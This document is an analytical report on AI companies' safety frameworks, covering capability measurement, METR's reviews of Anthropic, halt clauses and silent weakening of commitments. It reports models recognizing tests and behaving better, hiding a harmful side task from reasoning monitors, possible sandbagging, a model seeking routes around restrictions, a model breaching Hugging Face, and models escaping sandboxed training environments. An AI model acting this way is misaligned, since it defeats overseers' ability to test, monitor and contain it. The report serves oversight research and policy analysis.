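Trials with people can stop working too. METR had been running a randomized trial of how much AI speeds up experienced software developers. Some developers declined to take part, or held back particular tasks, because they expected AI to make that work faster. The trial therefore missed some of the work AI helped with most, and METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than the raw data suggest. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

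Anthropic had run into this problem with Claude Opus 4.6. The company used several tests to rule out a model's ability to do the work of an entry-level researcher. On one set, based partly on Anthropic's own past projects, Opus 4.6 scored 0.613, just above the 0.6 threshold for ruling this out. On another set, it reached or nearly reached the maximum score on most tasks. It solved an average of 21.24 out of 45 hard software problems, slightly under the threshold of half.

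In one Anthropic test, whether Opus 4.6 crossed the threshold depended on how much work the testers had put into the software around it. The model had to speed up a kernel, a piece of low-level code that runs on AI chips. The threshold was a 300-fold speed-up, which represented about 40 hours of expert work. Opus 4.6 reached 190-fold in the standard setup, according to *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of a later model's test results. With an experimental scaffold, the program that manages a model's tools and attempts, it reached 427-fold.

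### Sixteen employees

When its tests were no longer informative, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff. It asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and scaffolding. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely and two said it was already possible, according to the model's system card (the document of test results that accompanies a release), quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*.

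Anthropic then contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely". Some of their other answers looked inconsistent with this, such as doubts that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic concluded that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. It called this "a gray zone" and released the model.

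Peter Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought that Anthropic's original commitments would probably have required a temporary halt. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the first version of the policy promised a pause if adequate safeguards weren't ready before the next level. Mowshowitz broadly accepted that Opus 4.6 was close to the threshold but not quite there. He objected more to the question Anthropic had asked 16 employees, which was whether replacement was more than 50 percent likely. If all 16 had put the chance at 40 percent, all 16 would have answered "unlikely". That result can't show that replacement has been ruled out, and a company that means to stop at 1 percent can't use it to decide whether to stop.

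### METR's outside review

METR examined this evidence in detail when it reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report on automated research. That part argued that Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR began the review on 6 March 2026, when the model was already on sale, and published it on 8 May.

Anthropic gave METR a confidential supplement with the survey questions, details of the follow-up conversations, an internal review of the report and some results from its monitoring for faster progress. METR could discuss these with Anthropic's staff, but it saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations. Anthropic could redact sensitive information or veto publication, but did neither.

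METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) accepts Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low but finds the evidence Anthropic gave for it inadequate. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on that evidence alone. It agreed because its own tests indicated that Opus 4.6 was not capable enough, and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research.

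Many of METR's objections concerned the survey:

- The lowest answer available was "<50% chance", so an employee could not distinguish a negligible chance from a substantial one.
- The survey's title and wording suggested that its purpose was to rule the ability out.
- Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk, which could push the results one way. METR saw no sign of strong pressure.
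- Sixteen people is a small sample, and METR's own trials had made it doubt that people judge AI's effect on their work accurately.

In the original version of its review, METR (2026) also objected that Anthropic had counted one of the five employees as a "no" even though that employee never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. METR expected Anthropic to correct this, and dropped the objection from a second version.

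METR also questioned the threshold itself. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analyzed the results while people chose only the overall direction, it would fall short of full automation but could still speed up AI progress enormously. For future surveys, METR recommended neutral wording, more participants and an answer option such as "<1% chance".

The review is careful and probably reached the right conclusion. But part of the evidence that persuaded METR came from releasing the model to the public, which the tests were supposed to justify. A company that stops by default won't have this kind of evidence when it must decide.

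### A threshold of two and an estimate of 1.9

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports, with varying access. The series began with the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In March 2026, METR reviewed an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). A lighter review in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied solely on the company's internal report for August. Anthropic again had a veto that it did not use.

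METR's work on research automation that autumn went much deeper. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). One result was the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), in which METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

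Anthropic now defines its threshold for automated research by the speed of progress. Under the policy in force since July, it meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI automation is plausibly the reason (Cotra, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). In August, the company judged that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*), though it had become less confident of this judgment (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns*, 2026).

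METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on its capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

Because the interval from 1.5 to 2.8 includes two, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. A company that had to show its speed was below two would fail, but it could carry on if it had to act only after somebody showed that its speed was above two. Anthropic's wording mixes the two approaches. The company must observe or expect the doubling, but AI need only be "plausibly" responsible for it.

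Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. In the filing for its share sale, Anthropic wrote only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding recent internal models had raised the estimated speed from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the earlier rate.

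### Models that recognize tests

Even a test that is hard enough can mislead if the model behaves differently during testing. METR wrote in early 2026 that AI systems typically detect when they are being tested and behave better then. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 could often tell a test from real use even when it didn't mention this in its reasoning. When researchers suppressed the network's internal patterns for this awareness, some kinds of misbehavior rose modestly in automated audits.

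Outside testers can struggle to assess a model that recognizes tests. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, could not reach a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 in the time it had because the model so often remarked on being tested. The UK AI Security Institute, which had three working days with an early version of the model, found that Opus 4.6 mentioned tests less than its predecessor did but was better at recognizing them when asked. A tester who counted only the remarks would have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

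Awareness matters most for tests of how a model behaves, where a company often wants to argue from a long run without any failures. Suppose a model misbehaves with probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent trials. The chance that it never does so is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that would still leave a 5 percent chance of a clean run satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

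After 300 clean trials, the company can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 1 percent. To be equally confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, it needs 30,000 clean trials. Even a small rate can matter at scale, since a model that does a million tasks a day and fails at 1 percent of them fails 10,000 times a day.

The calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in the trials as in real use. If it recognizes 90 percent of tests and always behaves well in those, only 30 of the 300 trials are informative, and the bound is about 10 percent. If it recognizes every test, 300 clean trials are compatible with any failure rate in real use, and running 3,000 more wouldn't narrow the range. The company usually doesn't know how many tests the model recognizes, so it can't correct for this.

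Trials must also be independent, and the monitors must catch failures. Thirty slight variations on each of ten scenarios may provide little more evidence than ten trials. If the monitors catch only half of all failures, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles, to 2 percent after 300 clean trials. According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic learned only from a later review that models in one of its evaluations had unintended access to the internet.

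### Reasoning that reveals less

A model's written reasoning can also reveal deliberate underperformance on dangerous tasks. Anthropic checked a random sample of 1,000 test transcripts from several versions of Opus 4.6. Another Claude model graded them, and a researcher examined the suspicious ones. They found no explicit underperformance, so by the rule above, it probably occurs in fewer than 0.3 percent of such transcripts. But Anthropic acknowledged that this kind of check could easily miss subtle underperformance that the model never puts into words.

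Models' written reasoning may also be getting less useful to monitors. In one exercise, a model has an ordinary task and a harmful side task that it should keep hidden. Earlier Claude models tended to mention the side task when they could reason at length. Opus 4.6 was much better at avoiding this. Finding nothing suspicious in such a model's reasoning is therefore weaker evidence of good behavior than it would be for an older model.

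Much of Anthropic's safety argument now depends on its claim that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", such as reasoning or acting without leaving a visible trace. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that models might have stronger covert capabilities, and recognize tests more often, than the company believes. If the claim about covert capabilities is wrong, many of the report's other claims fail too, as Anthropic concedes. Several pieces of evidence that seem separate therefore depend on the same claim, so a company shouldn't count them as independent reasons for continuing.

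### Failures that appear only in use

Some failures don't appear until people give a model real work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model trained to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, staff saw kinds of misbehavior that the existing tests had missed. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In some cases each action seemed acceptable but the whole sequence did not, so checking actions one at a time was no longer enough.

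OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, and added a monitor that follows the whole task and can interrupt it. It then replayed a small set of the earlier situations. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI then restored limited access.

OpenAI concludes that tests before deployment need to be paired with limited, monitored use. This is a serious argument against stopping whenever a test is unclear, because a small trial inside the company may be the only way to get a better answer. The model is also less likely to identify real work as a test. But this approach relies on the company noticing failures in time and being able to reverse them. And if the limit covers internal deployment, the trial itself crosses it. A limit that allows such trials has to state how many people may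 use the model, what it may access, and how long the trial may last, so that limited use doesn't become ordinary use while the test result is still unclear.

### How large the safety margin must be

A company can prepare for unclear results by stopping well before the level it fears. Besides progress between tests, the margin has to cover the time needed to act on a result and the chance that the result is too low:

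$$m \geq r\,(t_{\text{test}} + t_{\text{act}}) + e$$

Here $r$ is the rate of progress, the two times are how long it takes to test and to act, and $e$ is the measurement error.

Northfield's limit corresponds roughly to a time horizon of one month, or about 170 working hours. Northfield may wait up to four months for a new test result, and it then needs two more months to halt the work and secure the model. If horizons double every four months, the horizon grows by a factor of 2.8 in those six months.

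Northfield can base its allowance for measurement error on a real estimate. METR (2026) put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at around 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The upper end is 4.2 times the central estimate. Because time horizons grow by multiplication, Northfield multiplies the two factors, which gives a margin of about 12. It should stop when the measured horizon reaches roughly 14 hours, even though the horizon it fears is a month.

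| Doubling time | Time to test and act | Measurement error | Stop at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 6 months | 4.2 times | 14 hours |
| 2 months | 6 months | 4.2 times | 5 hours |
| 4 months | 3 months | 4.2 times | 24 hours |
| 4 months | 6 months | 2.1 times | 29 hours |

If progress becomes twice as fast, the stopping point drops to about five hours, close to METR's central estimate for Opus 4.5. Northfield would need to lower its limit just as its models were improving fastest, when it would least want to. It could instead test and act faster, which in this example allows a limit of 24 hours, or measure more precisely, which allows 29. But both limits are above the 16 hours at which METR could no longer give a firm figure for Mythos Preview, so Northfield would have to build and time much longer tasks before it could use either.

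## Writing a halt clause that can be checked

A company that has settled on a measure, a level and a burden of proof still has to write the clause that requires it to stop. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* contains one of the plainest. If a model reaches Critical capability, the company must "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard". For hacking, Critical means roughly that a model with the right tools can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

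Whoever writes a clause like this makes eight choices: the trigger, the deadline for judging whether a model has met it, who judges, what stops, what happens if nobody decides, which exceptions apply, what the public learns, and what allows work to restart. OpenAI's sentence covers the trigger, what stops, and the restart. OpenAI addresses some of the others elsewhere in the document and leaves a few open.

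### Trigger, deadline and default

Outsiders can check a trigger most easily if it is an event with a number and a date. OpenAI comes close with its Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. A model crosses it by causing a generational improvement, like the one from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months. Outsiders could track this roughly from release dates and benchmark scores. But the trigger comes late. If "several" means three, OpenAI would make fifteen months' worth of progress, at the 2024 pace, before it had to stop. OpenAI also lists an earlier sign, "a superhuman research-scientist agent", but gives no test for one. Google DeepMind's matching level is AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", with no number.

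A trigger can also fail because the company misjudges its own model. During testing in July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as Sol, one of its existing models, which adds about 20 percent to the computing cost. The new rule is better because it covers a whole class of models, whether or not anyone is worried about a particular one. But outsiders can't check compliance unless OpenAI explains how it measures "Sol capability".

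The new monitors are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity, but OpenAI's staff have no deadline for deciding whether a model is Critical. When a result is borderline, the company's Safety Advisory Group can ask for deeper research, and the framework sets no time limit on it. Adding a deadline is probably the easiest way for a company to improve a halt clause. If the company also publishes its test dates, anyone can check whether it met the deadline.

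A deadline also needs a default in case nobody decides in time. DeepMind has a good one for releasing models that have reached a critical level. "The appropriate governance function" must first accept the remaining risk, so the model stays inside the company if that body does nothing. OpenAI's halt, by contrast, begins once the company finds that a model is Critical, so development can continue while the question is open.

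OpenAI has sometimes been stricter than this in practice. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second policy published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements, OpenAI reports that it has treated models as over a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they were. This statement does not commit OpenAI to doing the same next time.

### Who decides, what stops and who finds out

A checkable clause names the person or body that decides. DeepMind doesn't identify its "appropriate governance function", so an outsider wouldn't know whom to ask whether it had met. OpenAI is much clearer. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, and the board can reverse it. The same leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group's members for one-year terms and can decide without them, since the group has no power to "filibuster". The public therefore knows whom to hold responsible, but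 that person has strong commercial reasons to proceed.

"Further development" could mean training one model, training any stronger model, or all research that might lead to one. The phrase also leaves unclear whether employees may keep using the halted model to write code for its successor. A checkable clause lists separately what happens to training, internal use, release and the sale of existing models. Outsiders would quickly notice if a company broke its commitments on release or sales, but they can't see training or internal use, so for those the clause has to specify what records the company will keep and who may inspect them. Sales of older models can normally continue, because stopping them would hurt customers without making the new model any safer, but they should stop if the danger turns out to be in a model already on sale.

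Some training may also need to continue. In August 2026 OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it did "smaller-scale training and evaluations", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. This is reasonable, since a company can hardly learn to train a model safely without training anything. But "smaller-scale" could describe a run of almost any size. A cap on computing power would let an inspector tell an experiment from a continuation of the halted run.

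The current rules are weakest on public notice. OpenAI promises to publish its test results and reasoning for "major deployments". A company doesn't deploy a halted model, so OpenAI could keep that promise without ever mentioning the halt. Google DeepMind would "aim to share relevant information" with governments about a model that poses a serious unmitigated risk to public safety, but it doesn't promise to tell the public. A company could do better by announcing each halt and its scope within a fixed number of days and, when no halt is in force, by saying so at regular intervals. If a regular statement didn't appear, outsiders would know to ask why.

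### Wording at Meta, xAI and Microsoft

In version 1.1 of its *Frontier AI Framework*, Meta wrote that if a model reached the critical risk threshold and Meta could not mitigate the risk, "we will stop development". The successor, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, replaces those words with "we will implement the measures outlined" and a reference to a table. Readers now have to consult the table to learn what happens, and Meta could change the table without changing the sentence.

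The same revision broadened the trigger. Previously, a model had to "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario; now it only has to "substantially contribute" to it. This is an improvement, because someone could rarely show that a model was the only way to do something. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) presents the new version as "more rigorous", which is fair for the trigger but not for the sentence about stopping.

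xAI, which makes the Grok models, has also moved away from very loose language. In August 2025, xAI (2025) described thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize", so it could have complied without using any of them. In its June 2026 framework, xAI (2026) promises to keep evaluating whether new kinds of risk are serious enough to cover, and to "update our control architectures accordingly". This is firmer, but xAI could update its controls without pausing any work. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, Microsoft (2026) describes its approach as "flexible and durable" and expects to revise the document significantly over time, so anyone relying on a promise in it should note which version they read.

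OpenAI's wording may also be about to change. In April 2025 the company wrote that it expected to update its framework again before any of its models became Critical. It announced a rewrite on 18 August 2026, and on 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra as the company's first Critical model under the existing text. At the end of September, OpenAI was still "working on a framework" for the safety documentation it wanted before training runs. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's current practice in November, but no rewritten *Preparedness Framework* appears to be public as of early December. The 2025 halt clause therefore seems to remain in force, although OpenAI considers the document out of date.

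### Twelve frameworks, 65 criteria

The most detailed comparison of these documents is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the nonprofit SaferAI. It scores twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company on each criterion, it gives a percentage, the quotations and reasoning behind it, and a suggested improvement.

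Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so a large part of the shortfall isn't due to the difficulty of the science.

The four highest-scoring companies got 50 percent on the criterion for putting development on hold, and the other eight got 25 percent or less. At about the same time, METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve frameworks. The two results are consistent if several companies had a halt clause but wrote it too vaguely to earn much credit. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing, and that it is often unclear who has the final say or a veto.

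The scores measure documents, so a careful company with a short policy would do badly. They also involve judgment and depend more on whether a commitment exists than on how good it is. Aviation may be a harsh standard for a field this young. Still, the scoring is unusually easy to challenge, because anyone who disagrees with a score can look up the quotation behind it.

At least five of the twelve frameworks have changed since METR listed them. Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft issued new versions in 2026, and xAI replaced its framework on 31 December 2025 and again in June. DeepMind's April update was its only version released without a press release, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

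In the Future of Life Institute's later grading of AI companies, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh, with a failing grade. The index covers six areas of safety practice, so a change in rank doesn't show whether either company's halt clause got better or worse.

### When a rival goes first

Stelling and colleagues also found that several companies measure their risk relative to competitors' risk. OpenAI's policy of this kind attracted attention in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, though it had previously promised to release nothing above "medium risk". Safety experts disagreed about the changes.

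The exception is narrower than that summary suggests. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It may then lower the safeguards it requires in that area if three conditions hold:

- Doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change.
- Its safeguards stay more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to support this.

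The argument for such an exception is that if a rival already offers the same dangerous help without safeguards, a malicious user will probably go there. OpenAI's strict safeguards would then prevent few attacks while still keeping biologists and security engineers from getting help with legitimate work. The requirement to acknowledge the change also supports the exception, because a company under heavy competitive pressure may well relax its rules somehow, and doing so in public is better than quietly redefining a threshold.

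But small additions to risk can accumulate. Suppose five companies each release a model that has a 10 percent chance of giving a determined amateur the help they need, and that the models' weaknesses are unrelated. With $n$ models to try, the amateur succeeds with probability

$$1-(1-0.1)^n$$

This is 10 percent with one model and 41 percent with five. Each company after the first adds at most 9 percentage points, so each could call its own contribution modest. Real models share many weaknesses, so the true total would be lower, but still higher than what any company sees when it considers only its own release.

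OpenAI's exception also has no expiry date, so OpenAI doesn't have to restore its earlier safeguards if the rival repairs or withdraws its model. OpenAI itself confirms the facts that would justify using the exception, perhaps with little information about how the rival's safeguards work. It can also get around the three conditions, because the Safety Advisory Group already considers "the baseline risk from other deployments" when it makes an ordinary judgment about whether safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI need not tell the public how much this affected the judgment.

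The argument about malicious users doesn't apply to a model that might escape human control. A rival's dangerous model doesn't make OpenAI's less likely to escape, and a second such model adds to the danger. Google DeepMind partly recognizes this difference. It lists rivals' models as a factor in judging the risk of misuse, but not in judging whether it has adequately controlled a model that could speed up AI research. It may still decide that its security is adequate because it matches what others apply to similar models. OpenAI's exception covers all its risk areas, including AI self-improvement. A narrow exception for releases seems defensible, but a rival having done the same is a poor reason to resume training a model that the company can't yet control.

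### What could justify resuming

OpenAI's halt ends once the company has "specified" adequate safeguards. Read literally, this would let it resume after writing down what the safeguards must achieve, before building them. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI requires safeguards to sufficiently reduce the risk during the development of a Critical model, so it probably intended more than a specification. A good restart condition would make clear whether the safeguards must be built or only specified.

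The condition OpenAI set for its largest training run in August 2026 was to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", according to Help Net Security. Alignment here means that a model does what its developers intend. Almost any encouraging test result would count as more evidence, so an outsider could not tell when OpenAI had met the condition.

A fixed date would be easy to check, but reaching it would show only that time had passed. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that slowing down should mean giving companies "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. Under that approach, the people who write the standard have to specify what a company must show to meet it.

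Many researchers would want the company to present a safety case before it restarts training. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a report that sets out, step by step and with evidence, why a system is safe enough for the setting in which people will use it. Aviation and nuclear power already use such reports. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) likewise describes an argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A restart case for training is harder to write because the system doesn't exist yet, so the company has to argue from its current model to the stronger one that training will produce.

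Stelling and colleagues explain that safety cases for AI typically rely on one or more of three arguments. The first is that the model lacks the dangerous ability. After a halt, this argument works only if the alarm was false. Better tests might show, for example, that the model never reached the threshold.

Another argument is that safeguards would prevent harm even if the model attempted it. The company can test this directly. In October 2026, *Securing our frontier model training environment* described how OpenAI moved training into offline environments and had its strongest models try to break out. The models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new routes and communicate between tasks that should have been isolated. OpenAI learned about real vulnerabilities, which is much more useful than a general assurance that the environment is secure. But a test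 by today's strongest model can't establish that the environment will contain the model the next training run produces.

The remaining argument, that the model is unlikely to attempt harm at all, is the hardest to support because a model that recognizes tests may behave well only during them. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that how long OpenAI's efforts last will depend partly on "how hard it is to verify alignment internally".

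Zach Stein-Perlman's objection, that nobody yet knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe, is therefore serious. OpenAI nearly concedes it, calling safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepting that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. Its later proposal for shared limits also leaves open how a developer would pass the first check, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

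If the objection is right, a demanding restart condition could keep a company stopped for years. Some people would welcome that. A company that didn't expect such a long halt when it signed would probably rewrite the condition rather than stay stopped.

One way out is to resume in stages. The company shows that its safeguards hold for a small, stated increase in ability, trains that far, stops and tests again. Each step then relies on a shorter extrapolation. The risks still add up, however. If every stage carries a 1 percent chance of an undetected disaster, ten stages carry

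$$1-0.99^{10} \approx 9.6\%$$

A reviewer who approves each stage because the risk of that stage looks small would make the same mistake as the five companies above. The clause should therefore set a limit on the total risk of the whole sequence, even though any estimate of that risk will be rough. Staged restarts backed by containment tests seem to be the best option available, but they support a claim that the company can limit the damage, which is weaker than a claim that the model is safe.

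### A vague clause, rewritten

After years of edits, the halt clause at Northfield, an invented developer, might read: "If a model shows dangerous capabilities, we will consider whether to pause development while we strengthen our safeguards, taking into account what other developers are doing." No outsider could show that Northfield had broken it. The eight changes below make it checkable, and the quoted sentences in them form the new clause.

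1. **Trigger.** "Every three months, we will give our most capable model, released or not, forty projects that each take a skilled engineer 14 hours. A score of 15 or more completed projects is the trigger." The length of 14 hours comes from the safety margin calculated earlier. A model that really succeeds half the time would complete 14 or fewer projects in only about 4 percent of test rounds, if the projects are independent. A score below 15 is therefore good evidence that the model fails at more than half. Northfield's original promise tolerated a score of 19, which is no evidence of this at all.

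2. **Deadline and default.** "We will publish each score within ten days of the scheduled test date. If we do not, we will act as though the model had reached the trigger." Northfield now gains nothing by delaying a test or arguing about its result.

3. **Decision-maker.** "An outside reviewer, whom we will name publicly a year in advance, runs the test and announces the score. Our executives and board may not postpone the halt." Naming the reviewer early stops Northfield from looking for a friendlier one after a bad result.

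4. **Scope.** "Within a day of reaching the trigger, we will stop training all unreleased models, stop using the tested model for research on stronger ones, and release no new models. We may keep selling models that scored below 15. We may run experiments to gather evidence for a restart, if together they use less than 1 percent of the computing power that went into the tested model." This replaces "consider whether to pause development". The cap leaves room for the small experiments that Northfield will need, and an inspector can check it against the company's computing records.

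5. **Rivals.** "If a rival has released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, the reviewer may allow us to release ours for 90 days at a time, with safeguards stronger than the rival's. Training will remain stopped." The old phrase about other developers could excuse anything. The new exception covers only misuse of a released model, and it expires unless the reviewer renews it.

6. **Notice.** "We will announce a halt within two days and list what has stopped. We will announce its end at least a week before work resumes. In every month without a halt, we will publish a statement that none is in force."

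7. **Restart.** "Training may resume when the reviewer publishes a report confirming two results: our monitors caught all of 300 hidden attempts at sabotage, and a team using our strongest model failed to break out of the training environment in four weeks of trying. Training must stop again when the score reaches 25, until the reviewer has repeated both tests." Catching all 300 attempts would support a miss rate below 1 percent, provided that the planted attempts resemble what a real model would try. This proviso is the weakest point of the new clause, and better wording can't fix it. The second stopping point limits how far Northfield can train on the strength of one approval.

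8. **Amendments.** "Changes to this clause take effect 90 days after we publish them, and never during a halt." Northfield's board could still repeal the whole clause, but it would have to give the public three months' notice, and it could not do so to escape a halt that had already begun.

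## How promises to stop have been weakened

Northfield's rewritten clause requires the company to publish any change 90 days before it takes effect. But to find out what changed, readers have to compare two long documents line by line or rely on the company's own summary of its edits. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how much those summaries leave out.

Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks. Seven of the developers had issued more than one version. Zhu compared twelve pairs of successive versions and traced 710 commitments through them. Any statement of what the company will do counted as a commitment, whether it was worded as "must" or only "may".

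### The silent revision rate

Zhu counted a change as material if it altered what a commitment covers, what triggers it, who has to act, how strongly it binds, what the company discloses, or what follows from a result. For each such change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction.

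AI companies have clearly weakened some of their promises, and they have not always announced the changes. Meta used to promise not to release a model that reached its "high" risk threshold. Since April 2026 it has allowed release with mitigations, and it lists the change in its changelog. Microsoft used to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and now does so at least every twelve. It described this in its changelog only as "adjusting the update cadence", so Zhu counts the change as partially announced. OpenAI promised in 2023 to keep giving outside researchers and governments access to test its models. In the 2025 version, outside testing is at OpenAI's discretion, and OpenAI did not include this change among the twelve items in its changelog.

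If a revision makes $M$ material changes, of which $P$ are partially announced and $S$ are silent, its silent revision rate is

$$\text{strict rate} = \frac{S+P}{M} \qquad\qquad \text{lenient rate} = \frac{S}{M}$$

The strict rate treats a vague mention as no mention at all, while the lenient rate gives the company full credit for it.

Anthropic's revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy from version 3.0 to 3.1, in April 2026, is small enough to work through. Zhu traced it separately from the twelve pairs and found 61 commitments and five material changes. Anthropic published a redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked, so a patient reader could find all five and the rate is zero. It also published two short written summaries. Someone who read only those would learn of three changes. They would also learn that Anthropic had changed how it uses internal feedback on its risk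 reports, but not whether the rule had become stricter or looser. They would learn nothing about a change to the rule for which internal models a risk report must cover. With the redline set aside, $M=5$, $P=1$ and $S=1$:

$$\text{strict} = \frac{1+1}{5} = 40\% \qquad\qquad \text{lenient} = \frac{1}{5} = 20\%$$

The redline is the better record, but six of the fifteen passages it marks are merely editorial. The reader has to work out which of the other nine matter and whether they weaken the policy.

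### Most changes are hard to find

For eight of the twelve pairs, the company published some account of its changes. Those eight revisions contain 392 material changes. Under the strict reading, 252 of them were silent, or 64 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 59 to 69. Under the lenient reading, 118 were silent, or 30 percent. The two readings differ on about a third of the changes, where the company named the general area but left readers to find the change themselves.

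| Revision | Material changes | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | 42 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
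| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 2025 to 2026 | 21 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |

The other four pairs belong to xAI, which has no rate because it published no account of any revision. In June 2026 xAI stopped requiring a dishonesty rate below one half on the MASK benchmark before releasing a model, and adopted a general judgment about acceptable risk instead. Meta went further in March 2025, when it replaced its framework file with a different text under the same version number. One of the two material differences was the deletion of the words "match or", after which the framework no longer covered models that only equaled the frontier.

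The strict rate of silence tended to be lower when a company listed more separate changes (a rank correlation of −0.58), but it had little to do with the number of words in the account (−0.24). Both correlations are rough because they cover only eight revisions. The strict rate was 60 percent before January 2026, when California's law began requiring companies to justify material changes, and 67 percent after.

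When companies changed an existing commitment, they usually loosened it. Zhu counted 306 such changes across all twelve pairs, and 230 of them, or 75 percent, weakened the commitment, removed it, or moved it to another document. This excludes 173 new commitments. If all of those counted as strengthenings, weakenings would make up 48 percent of all changes, but that would be too generous, because a new sentence may only give the company permission to do something. Still, the 75 percent figure alone makes the frameworks seem to be shrinking, although some, such as Meta's, have grown a great deal.

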